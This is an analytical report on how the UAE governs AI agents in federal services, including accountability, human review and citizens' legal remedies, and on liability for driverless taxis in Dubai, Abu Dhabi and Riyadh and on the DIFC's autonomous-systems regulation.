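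The target of a 90% improvement in accuracy makes sense only as a cut in errors, since a department that already gets 95 of every 100 decisions right cannot raise that figure by 90%. For that department, meeting the target would mean reducing errors from five in every 100 decisions to one in every 200. Checking the result would require knowing the error rate before the agents were introduced, but the Cabinet announced no baseline with the target.

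### Who answers to whom

The programme has a clear chain of command, which runs from the president down to individual employees.

| Level | Led by | Answers to | Announced measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, prime minister | The president | The overall 50% target |
| Ministerial Council for AI and Development | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister | The president and prime minister | None of its own; it reviews the programme's progress |
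| National Committee | Al Gergawi | Sheikh Mansour | The 50% target, divided into five tracks |
| Team in each ministry or entity | The minister or head of the entity | The Cabinet | Ability to adopt the change, speed, grasp of the technology and mastery of AI tools, plus the team's own targets |
| Employees | Their managers | The ministry or entity | Training, which counts towards promotion, appointment and appraisal |

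In April, Sheikh Mohammed put Al Gergawi in charge of a taskforce, which by 20 May was called the project's executive committee, with Al Gergawi as chairman. The National Committee appears to be a later name for the same body.

Each of the five tracks also has a named leader. Ohood Al Roumi, a minister of state, leads training, and Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, leads technology and data. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, leads internal operations. Two senior officials of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, Huda Al Hashimi and Mohammed bin Tuleiah, lead strategy and public services. Al Hammadi's track covers human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit, so a ministry's auditors will be adopting agents too. This could improve their work, because an agent can read every file instead of the sample a person would check, but it could also mean that one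 agent checks another without close human review of either.

The UAE assigns responsibility more clearly than the Saudi principles, which name several parties at once. Every federal entity has one person in charge of its agent programme, and everyone knows who it is, so a minister cannot easily blame the technology department.

But the minister answers to a Cabinet of fellow ministers, and mainly for progress. The Cabinet's May framework lets each team set its own targets and choose the indicators for judging the change. A conscientious team could count wrongful refusals, complaints and reversals, but the framework as announced would allow a team to count agents launched and hours saved instead.

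### Does judging ministers on speed undermine oversight?

In April, Sheikh Mohammed said that the government would assess ministers, directors general and entities partly on "their speed in implementing the new standards". This could give officials a reason to drop human checks, depending on what they are trying to speed up.

Departments can fairly easily combine fast decisions on individual cases with human review. Suppose a permit used to take ten working days, but an agent now approves most applications within minutes and an official has two working days to read each refusal before it goes out. Even unsuccessful applicants get an answer in a fifth of the old time, far better than the 50% cut that the strategy demands. Paying officials to read refusals could be expensive if the department refuses many people, but the department could not plausibly blame the time target for sending refusals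 that nobody had read.

The launch date is a more likely source of trouble. Testing how an agent handles similar names, missing records or badly scanned documents takes weeks and gives a ministry nothing to announce. An entity with 90 days to build an agent has a reason to shorten the tests, and a minister who is assessed on speed is unlikely to object. Most of the harm falls on applicants and appears only after the launch.

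The government can cite several safeguards. It plans a phased rollout "based on continuous performance and impact assessment", and the strategy includes an accuracy target alongside the time target. In April, the Cabinet also approved a guide for digital projects that recommends feasibility studies and pilots. Offices without AI also make mistakes, often slowly, so a cautious ministry that keeps its old procedures may be harming people in ways nobody measures.

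An accuracy target works only if the department notices its errors. If it counts as errors only the refusals that applicants successfully contest, it treats a refusal as correct whenever the applicant gives up. A department could avoid this by having officials from outside the team re-examine a random sample of refusals each month. The sample need not be large, and a minister would learn more about an agent from the results than from its launch date. The Cabinet could also help by giving ministers credit for delaying an agent that failed its tests.

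### "Human leads, AI enables"

Official descriptions differ on how much the agents will do alone. In the April announcement, Sheikh Mohammed said that AI models could already run a series of actions "without human intervention". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, from 12 May, describes models capable of "making decisions independently". The following week, Al Gergawi likened an agent to an extra team member who carries out tasks exactly as the person assigning them wants. The principle "human leads, AI enables" followed in August.

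These statements may be compatible. Officials announced the August principle for the strategic track, where ministers or senior officials set policy, while the remarks about independence mostly concern operations and services. On this reading, people keep the decisions about policy, and agents take over many of the decisions about individual applicants. An applicant whose form was wrongly rejected would then see no human involvement.

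The Week gives a more reassuring account, in which officials keep judgment over "consequential matters" while agents gain autonomy in execution and coordination. How much officials still decide then depends on which matters count as consequential. The strategic track includes frameworks for classifying tasks, which might define this, but the August announcement did not list the categories. A ministry that handles thousands of applications a week may treat a café permit as minor, even though it may be the most important decision of the year for an applicant who has already signed a lease.

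The government would avoid some of this difficulty if it let agents approve routine applications on their own but required an official to read any decision to refuse, cancel or fine. Departments would need exceptions for approvals that can do harm, such as licensing an unsafe kitchen. Still, the government can usually find and correct a mistaken approval by itself, whereas applicants have to get a mistaken refusal corrected themselves.

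#### The guide to designing services

The National Committee's practical guide, published in Arabic, comes closest to telling departments how an agent should treat the public. Its aim is a service that understands what a person needs and completes the request for them, according to Emarat Al Youm's *دليل موحد لتصميم الخدمات الحكومية بالذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026). According to the UAE Government's English summary (2026), assistants should identify the necessary steps, use information the government already holds, carry out "authorised actions" and see each request through. Departments should protect users' privacy and provide human support "when needed".

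The phrase "authorised actions" implies a limit on the agent, and departments will have to decide who sets it. A resident might authorise an assistant to submit a form, but only the department can authorise an agent to reject one. The summary includes no rule on logs, but a log should record both permissions and name the official who gave the second.

Human support is also different from human approval, which means that an official reviews a refusal before it goes out and can stop it. A department can provide support by putting a telephone number at the bottom of the refusal. The summary covers only support, and it leaves unclear whether the applicant or the agent decides when someone needs it. If the agent decides, it may not hand over cases in which it is confidently wrong, such as when it confuses one person with another.

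On privacy, the guide has to work with two policies the Cabinet approved in April. One makes digital records the official source of core data. The other has government bodies collect information once and share it, so people don't have to submit the same documents repeatedly. But an error in one department's records can then spread to several others, and the person affected may have trouble finding out where it started.

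### The AI and Data Authority

The new authority takes over the functions of the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator, and the UAE Data Office. According to Morgan Lewis, the Data Office never became fully operational.

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* describes the authority's very broad mandate. The authority proposes laws, leads the national AI strategy, manages government data, operates national data platforms, and oversees the design and delivery of digital services. It also sets AI standards, ensures that federal entities comply with them, and is supposed to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP. Morgan Lewis adds that nobody has yet said whether the authority or the telecommunications regulator will oversee connected devices, a category that could matter for driverless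 cars.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, the digital economy and remote work, chairs the authority that checks compliance. He also leads the agentic AI project's technology and data track, which built and launched the FedAI platform. Besides the usual objection to promoters acting as regulators, this creates a practical problem for ministries. An official who thinks the platform caused an agent's failure would have to raise it with the minister responsible for the platform, who may also influence how quickly that official's ministry gets its next project approved.

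Al Olama's staff know the systems, have access to them and can make technical changes without writing to another agency, so this arrangement is probably better for fixing bugs than a distant regulator would be. The arrangement is less suitable for deciding who was to blame for a failure. The functions announced in June do not include fining a ministry, suspending an agent or hearing complaints from the public, although the authority's detailed legislation could add such powers.

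### What critics want, and what the government has offered

The most detailed outside assessment comes from a closed-door roundtable on AI agents in government, held by ORF Middle East, the regional arm of an Indian think tank. The participants supported the technology and expected faster services, fewer repeated forms and easier access in several languages. But they wanted clear liability rules, a named official in charge of each highly autonomous system, full audit logs and independent certification before governments deploy agents widely. They also wanted ways to reach a human decision-maker, reverse decisions and shut an agent down quickly.

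Their advice on where to begin partly matches the UAE's choices. They considered licence renewals, parking and permit applications suitable for early use because these are numerous and carry little risk. However, they recommended robust human oversight and accessible appeals in tax matters, and one of the UAE's first four agents was for tax auditing. If that agent only helps auditors choose files, it does not conflict with their advice, but it is unclear from Middle East AI News' description whether that is all it does.

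A bigger disagreement is over sequence, because the roundtable favoured legislation before large-scale deployment. The UAE announced its target in April and its first agents in May, and it approved the overall strategy in November. A defender of the programme could reply that officials learn what rules they need by running small projects, and that a law written in early 2026 would already be out of date. This reply is reasonable when applied to four agents in controlled trials, but it gets weaker as 50 entities build their own.

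The Cabinet seems to accept the case for legislation in medicine. On 18 May, it ordered the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care that will cover licensing, accreditation, legal liability and patients' rights. It announced no equivalent for agents that decide on permits, taxes or benefits. Health care deserves priority because mistakes there can kill, but people who deal with other departments would benefit from similar liability rules.

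Some of the government's other measures partly address the critics' concerns. FedAI should make it easier to keep logs in one place and apply the same security rules to everyone. In November, the Cabinet also added a section on buying AI to the federal financial policies, which could require suppliers to hand over documentation and help with investigations. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site, describes an "Agent Control Tower" that AI systems and human reviewers would audit continuously. This would be a significant safeguard, but neither the Cabinet's announcement nor Al Bayan's long account of FedAI mentions it, so it is best treated as unconfirmed.

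The public announcements leave out several things that anyone assessing the programme from outside would need:

- the method for counting the 50%;
- the error rates of the first agents, and of the offices before them;
- the categories of decision that require an official's approval;
- the name of the body, if there is one, that must approve an agent before it goes into service;
- the division of liability between ministries and the 17 partners.

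The government could publish most of this without revealing anything sensitive. The contracts might contain commercial secrets, but a ministry could still state which party pays when an agent makes a mistake.

### The refused permit in the UAE

An emirate's economic department normally issues café licences, so the resident would be more likely to deal with a local agent than a federal one. The emirates have their own programmes. In October the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body, launched one to develop services with agentic AI, and 33 government entities are taking part, Al Bayan reported. Such agents could reach the public through existing apps. Abu Dhabi's Tamm offers more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow about 380, according to *Mira is a milestone* (Bin Bishr, 2026). To test the federal programme, suppose the café also needs approval from a federal department whose agent runs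 on FedAI.

When an AI agent decides an application, the law almost certainly treats the decision as the department's. An AI agent has no legal personality in the UAE, so it cannot hold a public power or answer for using one. Courts in the region usually define an administrative decision as the binding expression of an authority's will. A department might try to argue that it never formed any will because no official saw the file, but this would be a poor argument, since the department chose the agent, gave it access to the records and let it write to applicants in the department's name.

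If the licensing law gives a particular officeholder the power to refuse a licence, the resident could challenge the refusal by arguing that nobody with that power used it. Federal law has allowed government bodies to issue licences and decisions in electronic form since 2006, but the form of a decision is a separate matter from who makes it. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

Mira would complicate accountability. Suppose the resident applies through Mira, which fills in the form, and the licensing agent then confuses the resident with somebody else. Both agents belong to the government, but Mira is acting for the resident, so if it supplied the wrong details, the department might blame the resident's own assistant. Bin Bishr, who used to run Dubai's smart-city office, argues that people must control their AI agents. That control would have to include seeing exactly what Mira submitted.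 Sky News Arabia's *ميره وFedAI* (2026) describes Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for federal services. If it really becomes the only way to apply, a resident can hardly avoid the risk by filling in the form by hand.

The department may owe the resident very little explanation. UAE courts have generally required an authority to give reasons only where a statute says so. The UAE's Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) gives people a right to object to automated decisions with serious consequences, but it exempts government data and government authorities that process personal data, so it would not help here even if it were enforced. An explanation would still save time. If the refusal mentions unpaid fines, the resident can see at once that something is wrong. If it says only that the application did not meet the requirements, the resident may spend weeks revising a form that was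 already correct.

A UAE department would also have less excuse for this error than departments in many other countries. Every resident has an identity number, and the national UAE Pass system verifies people's identity online. An agent that matched records by number would not have confused two people with similar names. If the department let its agent match by name instead, that is good evidence of careless design.

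The resident should first complain in writing to the department and ask an official to look at the file. One of the four agents unveiled in May works in customer service, so another program might read the complaint first. This is harmless if the program passes the complaint on, but if it checks the same mismatched record, it may confirm the original mistake. The resident should ask for a person to review the complaint and keep a dated copy, because the date may matter in court.

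A federal court can overturn the refusal, because Article 102 of the constitution lets federal courts hear administrative disputes between individuals and the federation. Under a long-standing rule of federal civil procedure, a claimant has 60 days from notice of a decision to seek its annulment. A formal complaint to the authority interrupts that period, and if the authority has not replied after 60 days, the complaint counts as rejected. In the test case, correcting the mistake takes two months, so a resident who spent that time on phone calls instead of filing a complaint could miss the deadline.

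A case against an emirate's department may follow a different route, since Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own courts. Dubai normally requires a claimant to send the claim to the government's legal affairs department and allow two months for a settlement before suing.

The resident's best ground is that the refusal was based on unpaid fines that belong to another person. A court can annul a decision if the reason behind it does not exist. The resident would not need to explain how the model works or identify the company that built it. The department's logs would show which record the agent used, and UAE judges often appoint technical experts to examine such evidence. If the department has kept no logs, the resident can still prove the mistake with an identity number and a certificate showing no outstanding fines.

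Annulling the refusal does not normally grant the permit. The department has to consider the application again, and the agent could repeat its mistake unless someone has corrected how it matches names. The resident should therefore ask for an official to make the new decision.

Recovering the rent requires a separate claim under the civil code. A judgment that the refusal had no basis would help show that the department committed a harmful act, though the department could still argue that the resident signed the lease too early. The resident has three years to file that claim, compared with 60 days for annulment, so they can first seek the permit and open the café, then sue for the rent.

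## Driverless taxis in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

A resident who wants compensation for a wrongly refused permit has to base the claim on general rules written without software in mind. The pedestrian in the taxi collision is in a better position than the resident if the accident happens in Dubai, because a 2023 law specifies who must pay her. In Abu Dhabi and Riyadh, she would depend mostly on the civil codes.

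### Where the services stand

In December 2025, the robotaxis on trial in Dubai still carried safety drivers, who take over if the car makes a mistake, according to Gulf News' *RTA sets safety, licensing and operational standards for self-driving vehicles*. By the following summer, some cars had nobody in front. *Letter from Mideast* (Xia, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes a ride along the Jumeirah coast in a car with no driver and no steering wheel. The ride was with Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu that began commercial operations in Dubai in March.

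Uber began offering driverless Apollo Go cars in two coastal districts of Dubai, Jumeirah and Umm Suqeim, on 20 August (Cabral, 2026, *Uber and Baidu start driverless taxi service in Dubai*). Riders there who order an ordinary UberX or Comfort may get a driverless car, according to Gokulan (2026, *No driver, no problem?*). In November, Uber committed $50 million to a wider service that will include Downtown Dubai and the DIFC financial free zone by 2027 (The National, 2026, *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027*). In July, Hashmi (2026, *How to try Dubai's new driverless taxi for Dh5*) described a ride for five dirhams, about $1.40, less than half the minimum fare in an ordinary Dubai taxi.

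Abu Dhabi was the first of the three cities to remove the safety driver. In November 2025, its transport regulator issued two permits for commercial driverless service, which the law firm Bracewell (2026) describes as the first in the Middle East and North Africa. The permits went to the Chinese developer WeRide, which works with Uber, and to AutoGo, a local company that uses Apollo Go's technology. In Riyadh, the Transport General Authority opened a pilot in July 2025 with WeRide, Uber and a local firm, AiDriver. The cars served the airport and a few other sites and carried a safety officer.

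| City | Companies | Person in the front of the car | Who gives permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Apollo Go, also through Uber; Pony.ai planned to start in late 2026 | None on the fully driverless trips | Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) |
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide with Uber; AutoGo with Apollo Go | None under the November 2025 permits | Integrated Transport Centre |
| Riyadh | WeRide, Uber and AiDriver | A safety officer when the pilot opened | Transport General Authority |

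Fleet sizes are harder to compare. Xia reports that WeRide has more than 200 autonomous taxis in the Middle East, but that is a regional total. According to Bracewell (2023), Dubai aimed to have 4,000 self-driving taxis by 2030, all from the American company Cruise, which was to be the city's only provider until 2029. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Dubai found other suppliers, but a local company that counts on recovering money from a foreign developer after a crash may find that the developer has left the business.

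### Two permissions from one authority

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid issued Law No. 9 of 2023 as ruler of Dubai in April 2023, and it took effect in July. PwC's *Legal bulletin* (2026) describes a "two-gate" model, in which the RTA must license each vehicle before it uses a public road and also give the company a permit for the activity, such as carrying passengers. A company with a safe car but no plausible plan for running a service should not get the permit.

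Bracewell (2023) list eight conditions for the vehicle licence:

1. The RTA has already approved that type of vehicle.
2. The vehicle has a registration in its country of origin or export, with proof of use on public roads there.
3. It passes the RTA's technical examinations.
4. It reads traffic signs and handles rules of priority.
5. It meets the safety and security standards in the RTA's guide.
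6. It conforms to the UAE's specifications.
7. An insurer licensed in the UAE covers it.
8. It meets any other condition that the RTA's director general sets.

Singh and Shankar write in *Navigating the Road Ahead* that the insurance must cover harm to third parties. This protects pedestrians even if the fleet company has little money.

In November 2025, the RTA added technical requirements in Administrative Resolution No. 939. The manufacturer must certify that the car has completed successful road trials in its country of origin or in another jurisdiction the RTA accepts. Before starting commercial service, the company must now also test the car in Dubai, share the trial data and resolve any problem the RTA finds.

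These local tests must show that a car is safe in Dubai's climate, a sensible requirement because heat and dust can affect sensors. But the software in the taxi collision failed at an ordinary junction after dark. The test file would show whether anyone had tested that situation, and whether the RTA had raised a problem that the company then reported as fixed. Either fact could matter a great deal when the companies argue over who was to blame.

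The law's scope is somewhat uncertain. Alqaydi (2025), in *The Legal Nature of the Operator's Liability in Law No. 9*, reads its definitions as limited to Level 5, the highest level of automation, at which a car can drive anywhere in any conditions. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves only within a set area or set conditions. On Alqaydi's reading, the law would not cover the robotaxi services that now operate under it. A wider reading that includes Level 4 is better, because the definition excludes cars that merely assist a driver, and the law requires the RTA to choose the roads and zones where autonomous vehicles may operate, which would be an odd task if every such vehicle could drive anywhere.

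### What operators, agents and passengers must do

Articles 11 to 13 of the law, quoted by Alqaydi, set out the duties of three parties. The operator holds the RTA's permit. The agent is the exclusive local distributor, and an operator can buy an autonomous vehicle only through an agent. The passenger is anyone who uses the vehicle to travel.

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Operator | License and maintain the vehicle; explain to passengers how to change the destination and get out safely in an emergency; report accidents immediately; clear a broken-down vehicle from the road; supply data that the authorities request |
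| Agent | Provide a warranty, spare parts and workshops; employ trained technicians; update the driving system when road systems change |
| Passenger | Follow safety requirements; leave the vehicle's systems alone; bring in nothing that could affect its safety |

Alqaydi thinks the duty to report an accident falls on the passenger in practice. This is hard to reconcile with Article 11, which gives the duty to the operator. It would also work badly in a taxi, because the passenger might be a tourist who does not know whom to call, or the taxi might be empty.

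Resolution 939 also requires that an adult accompany children under 16, that software updates be timely and secure, and that the operator regain control without delay if the vehicle malfunctions. This last duty may do little in the taxi collision, because the software did not detect its own error and so the control room had no warning to act on.

According to *Driverless Cars and Delivery Drones*, by Saoudi, Abu Tayeh and Kim, only the agent may maintain, repair or modify an autonomous vehicle, including its driving system. A foreign developer that changes the car's behaviour through a remote update is arguably modifying it. The developer would be safer if it sent updates through the agent and kept a record of each one. A fleet company that allowed an unrecorded update would have trouble blaming the developer alone.

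Fines range from AED 500 to AED 20,000. The RTA can double them for a repeat violation within a year, up to AED 50,000, or about $13,600. Uber's $50 million commitment would cover more than 3,600 fines at that maximum, so fines alone are unlikely to change how a large company behaves. The RTA has much more leverage through the permit. Pinsent Masons noted that the earlier rules on trials allowed the RTA to suspend testing and cancel permits. A company that has just bought a fleet would fear a month's suspension far more than a fine.

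### A regulator with a target

The RTA has an unusually long list of jobs. It plans the sector, prepares the roads, sets routes and speed limits, writes the safety standards, and licenses and inspects the cars. It also receives and investigates complaints about permit holders and takes "the necessary measures". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Dubai issues new law to regulate autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes it as a licensing, regulatory and investigation body.

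Dubai wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030, and the RTA presented its 2020 rules on trials as a way to reach that target, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA enacts legislation governing trial runs of autonomous vehicles*. Dubai Media Office's official summary of the 2023 law, *Mohammed bin Rashid issues law regulating operations of autonomous vehicles in Dubai*, lists attracting investment among the law's aims.

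As with the federal AI and Data Authority, combining these roles makes quick fixes easier. If the software mishandles a junction, the RTA can ban the taxis from it that afternoon and repaint the markings the same week. In Pinsent Masons' *Dubai law promotes autonomous vehicle use on public roads*, Stephan Appt, a partner at the firm, calls Dubai an attractive test bed with "much less red tape" than Europe. He sees no sign that these powers make the city a difficult place to operate.

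This arrangement can create a conflict of interest after a serious injury. An investigator might have to ask whether the RTA approved the wrong route, set too high a speed or accepted a weak test, and a finding against the operator could slow progress toward the 2030 target. The police are a partial check, because they investigate injury accidents and the operator has to notify every relevant authority. But a police report usually establishes only how the accident happened, and the law leaves it mainly to the RTA to examine whether it should have licensed the software.

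### The operator pays first

Article 14 requires the operator to compensate people for injury or damage that the autonomous vehicle causes. The operator may then seek to recover the money from the party who caused the harm, under the general rules of liability. Pinsent Masons and Bracewell both treat this as strict liability or close to it. Alqaydi rejects that label and calls it "legal" liability, which exists only because a statute creates it. On any of these views, an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the operator was careless.

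A more practical disagreement concerns the operator's defences. According to Alqaydi, the operator cannot escape liability by proving that it was not at fault, that the accident was unforeseeable or that somebody else was responsible. Norton Rose Fulbright thinks the operator can still contest causation, as do Saoudi and colleagues.

These positions differ less than they appear to. Article 14 covers harm that the vehicle causes, so an operator must be able to argue that its vehicle did not cause the harm, for instance because the woman had already broken her leg in a fall before the taxi touched her. But an operator that blames the software accepts that the taxi caused the injury and tries to pass responsibility to the developer. The right of recovery would have little purpose if operators could avoid paying that way. The better reading is that the operator can dispute whether its taxi injured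 the woman, but cannot require her to seek compensation from the developer instead.

An operator facing a very large bill might argue that the third-party defence in the federal civil code overrides Dubai's Law No. 9, because the UAE constitution ranks federal laws above emirate laws. Alqaydi answers that a special rule prevails over a general one. She wrote under the 1985 code, which also supported her position because its third-party defence applied only where no law provided otherwise. Lawyers who rely on her argument today need to find the same exception in the 2026 code. A judge may in any case have little sympathy for a company that accepted a permit under Dubai's law and then objected to paying under it.

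The victim also has to know who the operator is. The law defines the operator as anyone with the RTA's permission to carry on the activity, including the vehicle's owner. Alqaydi finds this so vague that it could cover an agent or a leasing company. PwC describes the operator more narrowly, as the approved entity that runs the service from day to day. In the invented collision, one fleet company owns the car, runs the service and holds the permit, so it is clearly the operator. A real ride may involve a booking app, a developer, a fleet company and a leasing firm, and a pedestrian has no contract with any of them. Alqaydi expects the RTA to be able to identify the operator, which seems right, since the RTA issued the permit.

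Article 14 also protects the RTA from liability to third parties for harm caused by the use of autonomous vehicles. If the RTA had sent the taxi through a junction with badly worn markings, the woman would still receive her money from the operator. But Alqaydi treats the RTA's protection as an exception to the right of recovery too. On that reading, the operator and its insurer would pay for the RTA's mistake.

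### Following the money

Suppose the woman's compensation, including medical costs and lost earnings, comes to AED 300,000. The fleet company's insurance policy has an excess of AED 20,000, which is the part of each claim that the company bears itself. The federal traffic law forbids insurers to restrict their cover for deaths and injuries caused by vehicles, so assume the insurer pays the woman in full and then collects the excess from the company.

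An expert then examines the car. She concludes that the developer's software was 80% responsible and that the fleet company was 20% responsible, because it had missed a scheduled camera calibration. The developer's share is therefore

*0.8 × AED 300,000 = AED 240,000*

If the insurer and the fleet company divide this recovery in proportion to what each has paid, the payments look like this:

| Step | Payment | Amount (AED) |
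|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurer to the injured woman | 300,000 |
| 2 | Fleet company to the insurer | 20,000 |
| 3 | Developer to the insurer | 224,000 |
| 4 | Developer to the fleet company | 16,000 |

The developer finally bears AED 240,000, the insurer AED 56,000 and the fleet company AED 4,000. If a faulty camera had misled the software, the developer could seek part of its share from the camera's manufacturer. If the developer has gone out of business, steps 3 and 4 don't happen, and the insurer and the fleet company bear the loss. The main advantage of making the operator pay first is that the woman receives AED 300,000 in every case.

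The claims need very different evidence. The woman has to prove her injuries, that the taxi caused them, and who operated it. Medical records, the police report and the RTA's permit records should be enough. She does not need to know how the software interpreted its sensor data.

The operator's claim against the developer is much harder. Under Article 14, the general rules apply to this claim, so the operator must show what the developer did wrong, or at least that its act led to the harm. The log of the misclassification helps, but the developer could reply that no software recognises every pedestrian, that the uncalibrated camera produced a poor image, or that the fleet company used the car outside the conditions the developer had approved. To answer these arguments, the operator would need the software version, the sensor recordings and the update history, and probably an expert who could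 rerun the scene.

A sensible fleet company would settle much of this by contract before the first ride. PwC expects operators to pass risk to technology providers through contracts or insurance. The contract could fix how losses are divided and require the developer to hand over recordings within days of a crash and keep enough insurance or other security to pay what it owes. A large developer with few competitors may refuse some of these terms, so the local company could carry more of the risk than its share of the blame.

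The location of the junction may also matter. Law No. 9 applies in Dubai's free zones and in the DIFC, so the woman could rely on Article 14 there as well. But the DIFC, where Uber plans to offer driverless rides, has its own civil law, so the later dispute between the companies might follow different rules if the accident happened there.

### Who holds the driving data

Resolution 939 requires operators to keep an integrated electronic record of each vehicle's movements, maintenance, repairs, faults and accidents. They may not alter or delete these records without the RTA's approval. The RTA also collects and classifies data from autonomous vehicles and can demand more from the operator. But the developer is likely to hold the most revealing material, such as raw sensor recordings and the exact version of the software.

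The ban on deletion is a strong safeguard against a company removing incriminating records after a crash. However, PwC note that the detailed rules on access, retention and transfers abroad remain unsettled. The civil code gives a victim three years to sue, so if the RTA let operators delete records after one year, the woman might still have a valid claim after the best evidence was gone.

The woman may also have trouble getting the driving log. Article 11 forbids the operator to use its driving data for purposes unrelated to operating the vehicles unless the RTA agrees. The rule is meant to protect privacy, and a fair reading should allow the data to be used for an injured person's claim. But a reluctant fleet company could tell the woman's lawyer that it must ask the RTA before sharing the log. She does not need the log to claim from the operator, but she would need it to find out why the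 car hit her.

### Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and the federal traffic law

Abu Dhabi has no separate statute on autonomous vehicles. The Integrated Transport Centre, also called Abu Dhabi Mobility, grants permits under the supervision of the Smart and Autonomous Systems Council. Companies must first pass tests of their cars' performance, sensors and responses to traffic. The regulator then tracks the vehicles in real time on a digital platform that logs incidents and violations. It could learn of the taxi collision within moments, while a regulator that relies on periodic reports might wait weeks.

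Live monitoring helps the regulator more than the victim, since Abu Dhabi has no equivalent of Article 14. The permit may include terms on compensation, but the woman would have to find out what they were and whether she could enforce them. Her safest claim is under the civil code, which makes the custodian of machinery liable for the harm it causes.

UAE courts require a custodian to have actual control over the thing in their custody. Alqaydi doubts that anyone has such control over a fully autonomous car, and thinks it has passed to the car itself. If an Abu Dhabi court agreed, the pedestrian could lose her easiest claim.

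That argument is weaker for a fleet company than for a private owner asleep in the back seat, because the company decides when and where its taxis run, maintains them, monitors them from a control room and earns money from every trip. The presumption that the owner is the custodian also counts against the argument. Still, an article like Dubai's would save victims from having to rebut it.

The federal traffic law, Decree-Law No. 14 of 2024, does not provide one. It is the first federal law to deal expressly with self-driving vehicles, but it leaves their inspection, registration, licensing and testing to a Cabinet decision. The Cabinet also had to issue general executive regulations within six months of the law taking effect in March 2025. In August 2026, Bracewell still described both the decision and the regulations as forthcoming. The law's insurance rule does help the injured woman in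 Abu Dhabi, since it applies in every emirate.

Until the federal rules arrive, each emirate can keep making its own. Ras Al Khaimah, a smaller northern emirate, passed a law in January 2026 that requires driverless vehicles to switch to a safe mode when they can no longer drive themselves and to stay connected to secure control centres. A company that wants to run the same taxi in Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Ras Al Khaimah must satisfy three authorities, and later the Cabinet as well.

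Saudi Arabia divides the work differently. The Transport General Authority runs the Riyadh pilot, while the national standards body is responsible for the vehicle as a product. The standards body's board approved the Saudi *Technical Regulation Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) in July 2025, the month the pilot opened, and the official gazette published it on 31 October. Such a regulation can keep an unsuitable car off the market and give a court a standard for judging a manufacturer. The Saudi civil code's rules on custody and joint liability still govern compensation for the pedestrian.

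The argument over responsibility would be different if the taxi had a safety officer, as in the Riyadh pilot. If the officer had been looking at a phone when the taxi turned, the woman could blame the officer's carelessness, and the fleet company would answer for its employee. The developer would then say that the officer was there to catch such mistakes. The developer's responsibility may be clearer without an officer, although the accident is harder to prevent.

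### What the published figures can show

Dubai's robotaxi programme passed four million kilometres in August 2026 and had completed 7,613 passenger trips since its launch, according to TAG 91.1's *Dubai advances autonomous mobility as robotaxi travel tops 4 million km*. Al Bayan reported customer satisfaction of 97%.

Even if the 7,613 trips averaged 15 kilometres each, they would account for only about 114,000 of the four million kilometres, or less than 3%. Most of the distance must therefore come from testing, mapping and empty driving, and some of it dates from the period when safety drivers could correct the car's mistakes. This makes the total weak evidence of how the taxis perform with nobody at the wheel. The satisfaction score does not help either, because the people most at risk from a bad turn may be outside the car.

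Crash figures would be more useful. According to Bracewell, PwC and Gulf News, Resolution 939 requires operators to keep accident records and make them available to the RTA. None of the three mentions a duty to publish them. Abu Dhabi's incident log also goes to the regulator. In the United States, federal crash-reporting rules have created a record that the public can examine.

Without similar figures, outsiders cannot calculate how often Gulf robotaxis injure people, compare companies, or tell whether a software update made the cars safer. They also cannot assume that there were no crashes just because they saw no news of any, since newspapers may not report minor collisions.

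If Dubai's taxis had injured nobody in four million kilometres, their true injury rate could still be as high as 0.75 per million kilometres. This figure comes from a common statistical rule that when an event has not happened in *n* kilometres, the upper limit on its true rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*. Such a record would be useful for estimating the injury rate but would provide almost no information about the death rate, since human drivers in rich countries typically cover more than 100 million kilometres for each person killed.

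The RTA could make its figures much more informative by separating kilometres driven with a safety driver from those driven without one, and by listing each company's injuries, collisions and remote interventions. Insurers will get some of this information anyway, because most serious accidents lead to a claim. For now, a fleet company's insurance premium may be a better indicator of its cars' safety than any public data.

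## Dubai's financial free zone and its rule on autonomous systems

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a business district in Dubai with its own civil and commercial law. Its rule on autonomous systems, Regulation 10, came into force on 1 September 2023. Noqta (2026), a technology website, calls it the most specific set of binding AI obligations in the region. But it barely applies outside the zone, and no published decision has tested it.

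### A common-law district inside Dubai

The federal government and Dubai established the DIFC in 2004 to attract international finance. The zone's courts work in English and follow the common law, the English system in which judges build on earlier rulings, but federal criminal law still applies there. By August 2026, the zone's banks held $251 billion in assets and 52% of its firms used AI, up from 33% in 2024, according to *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026).

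The DIFC passed the first data protection law in the Gulf Cooperation Council in the year it opened. It added a Commissioner of Data Protection in 2007, according to its web page *Commissioner of Data Protection*. The current law dates from 2020. In the DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Commissioner's office describes the law as largely based on the British version of the European Union's data protection regulation, and refers firms to the British regulator's guidance where the office has issued none.

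The zone can legislate only for itself, so its data protection law requires some connection with the zone. The law covers companies incorporated in the DIFC, wherever they process data, and outside companies that process data in the zone under a stable arrangement. Processing takes place in the zone if the equipment or staff are physically there. In 2025, the DIFC considered also covering companies that merely offer goods or services to people in the zone or monitor their behaviour, but it dropped the idea, according to DLA Piper (2025). The "stable arrangement" test is still broad enough to catch many outside companies, according to Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law*.

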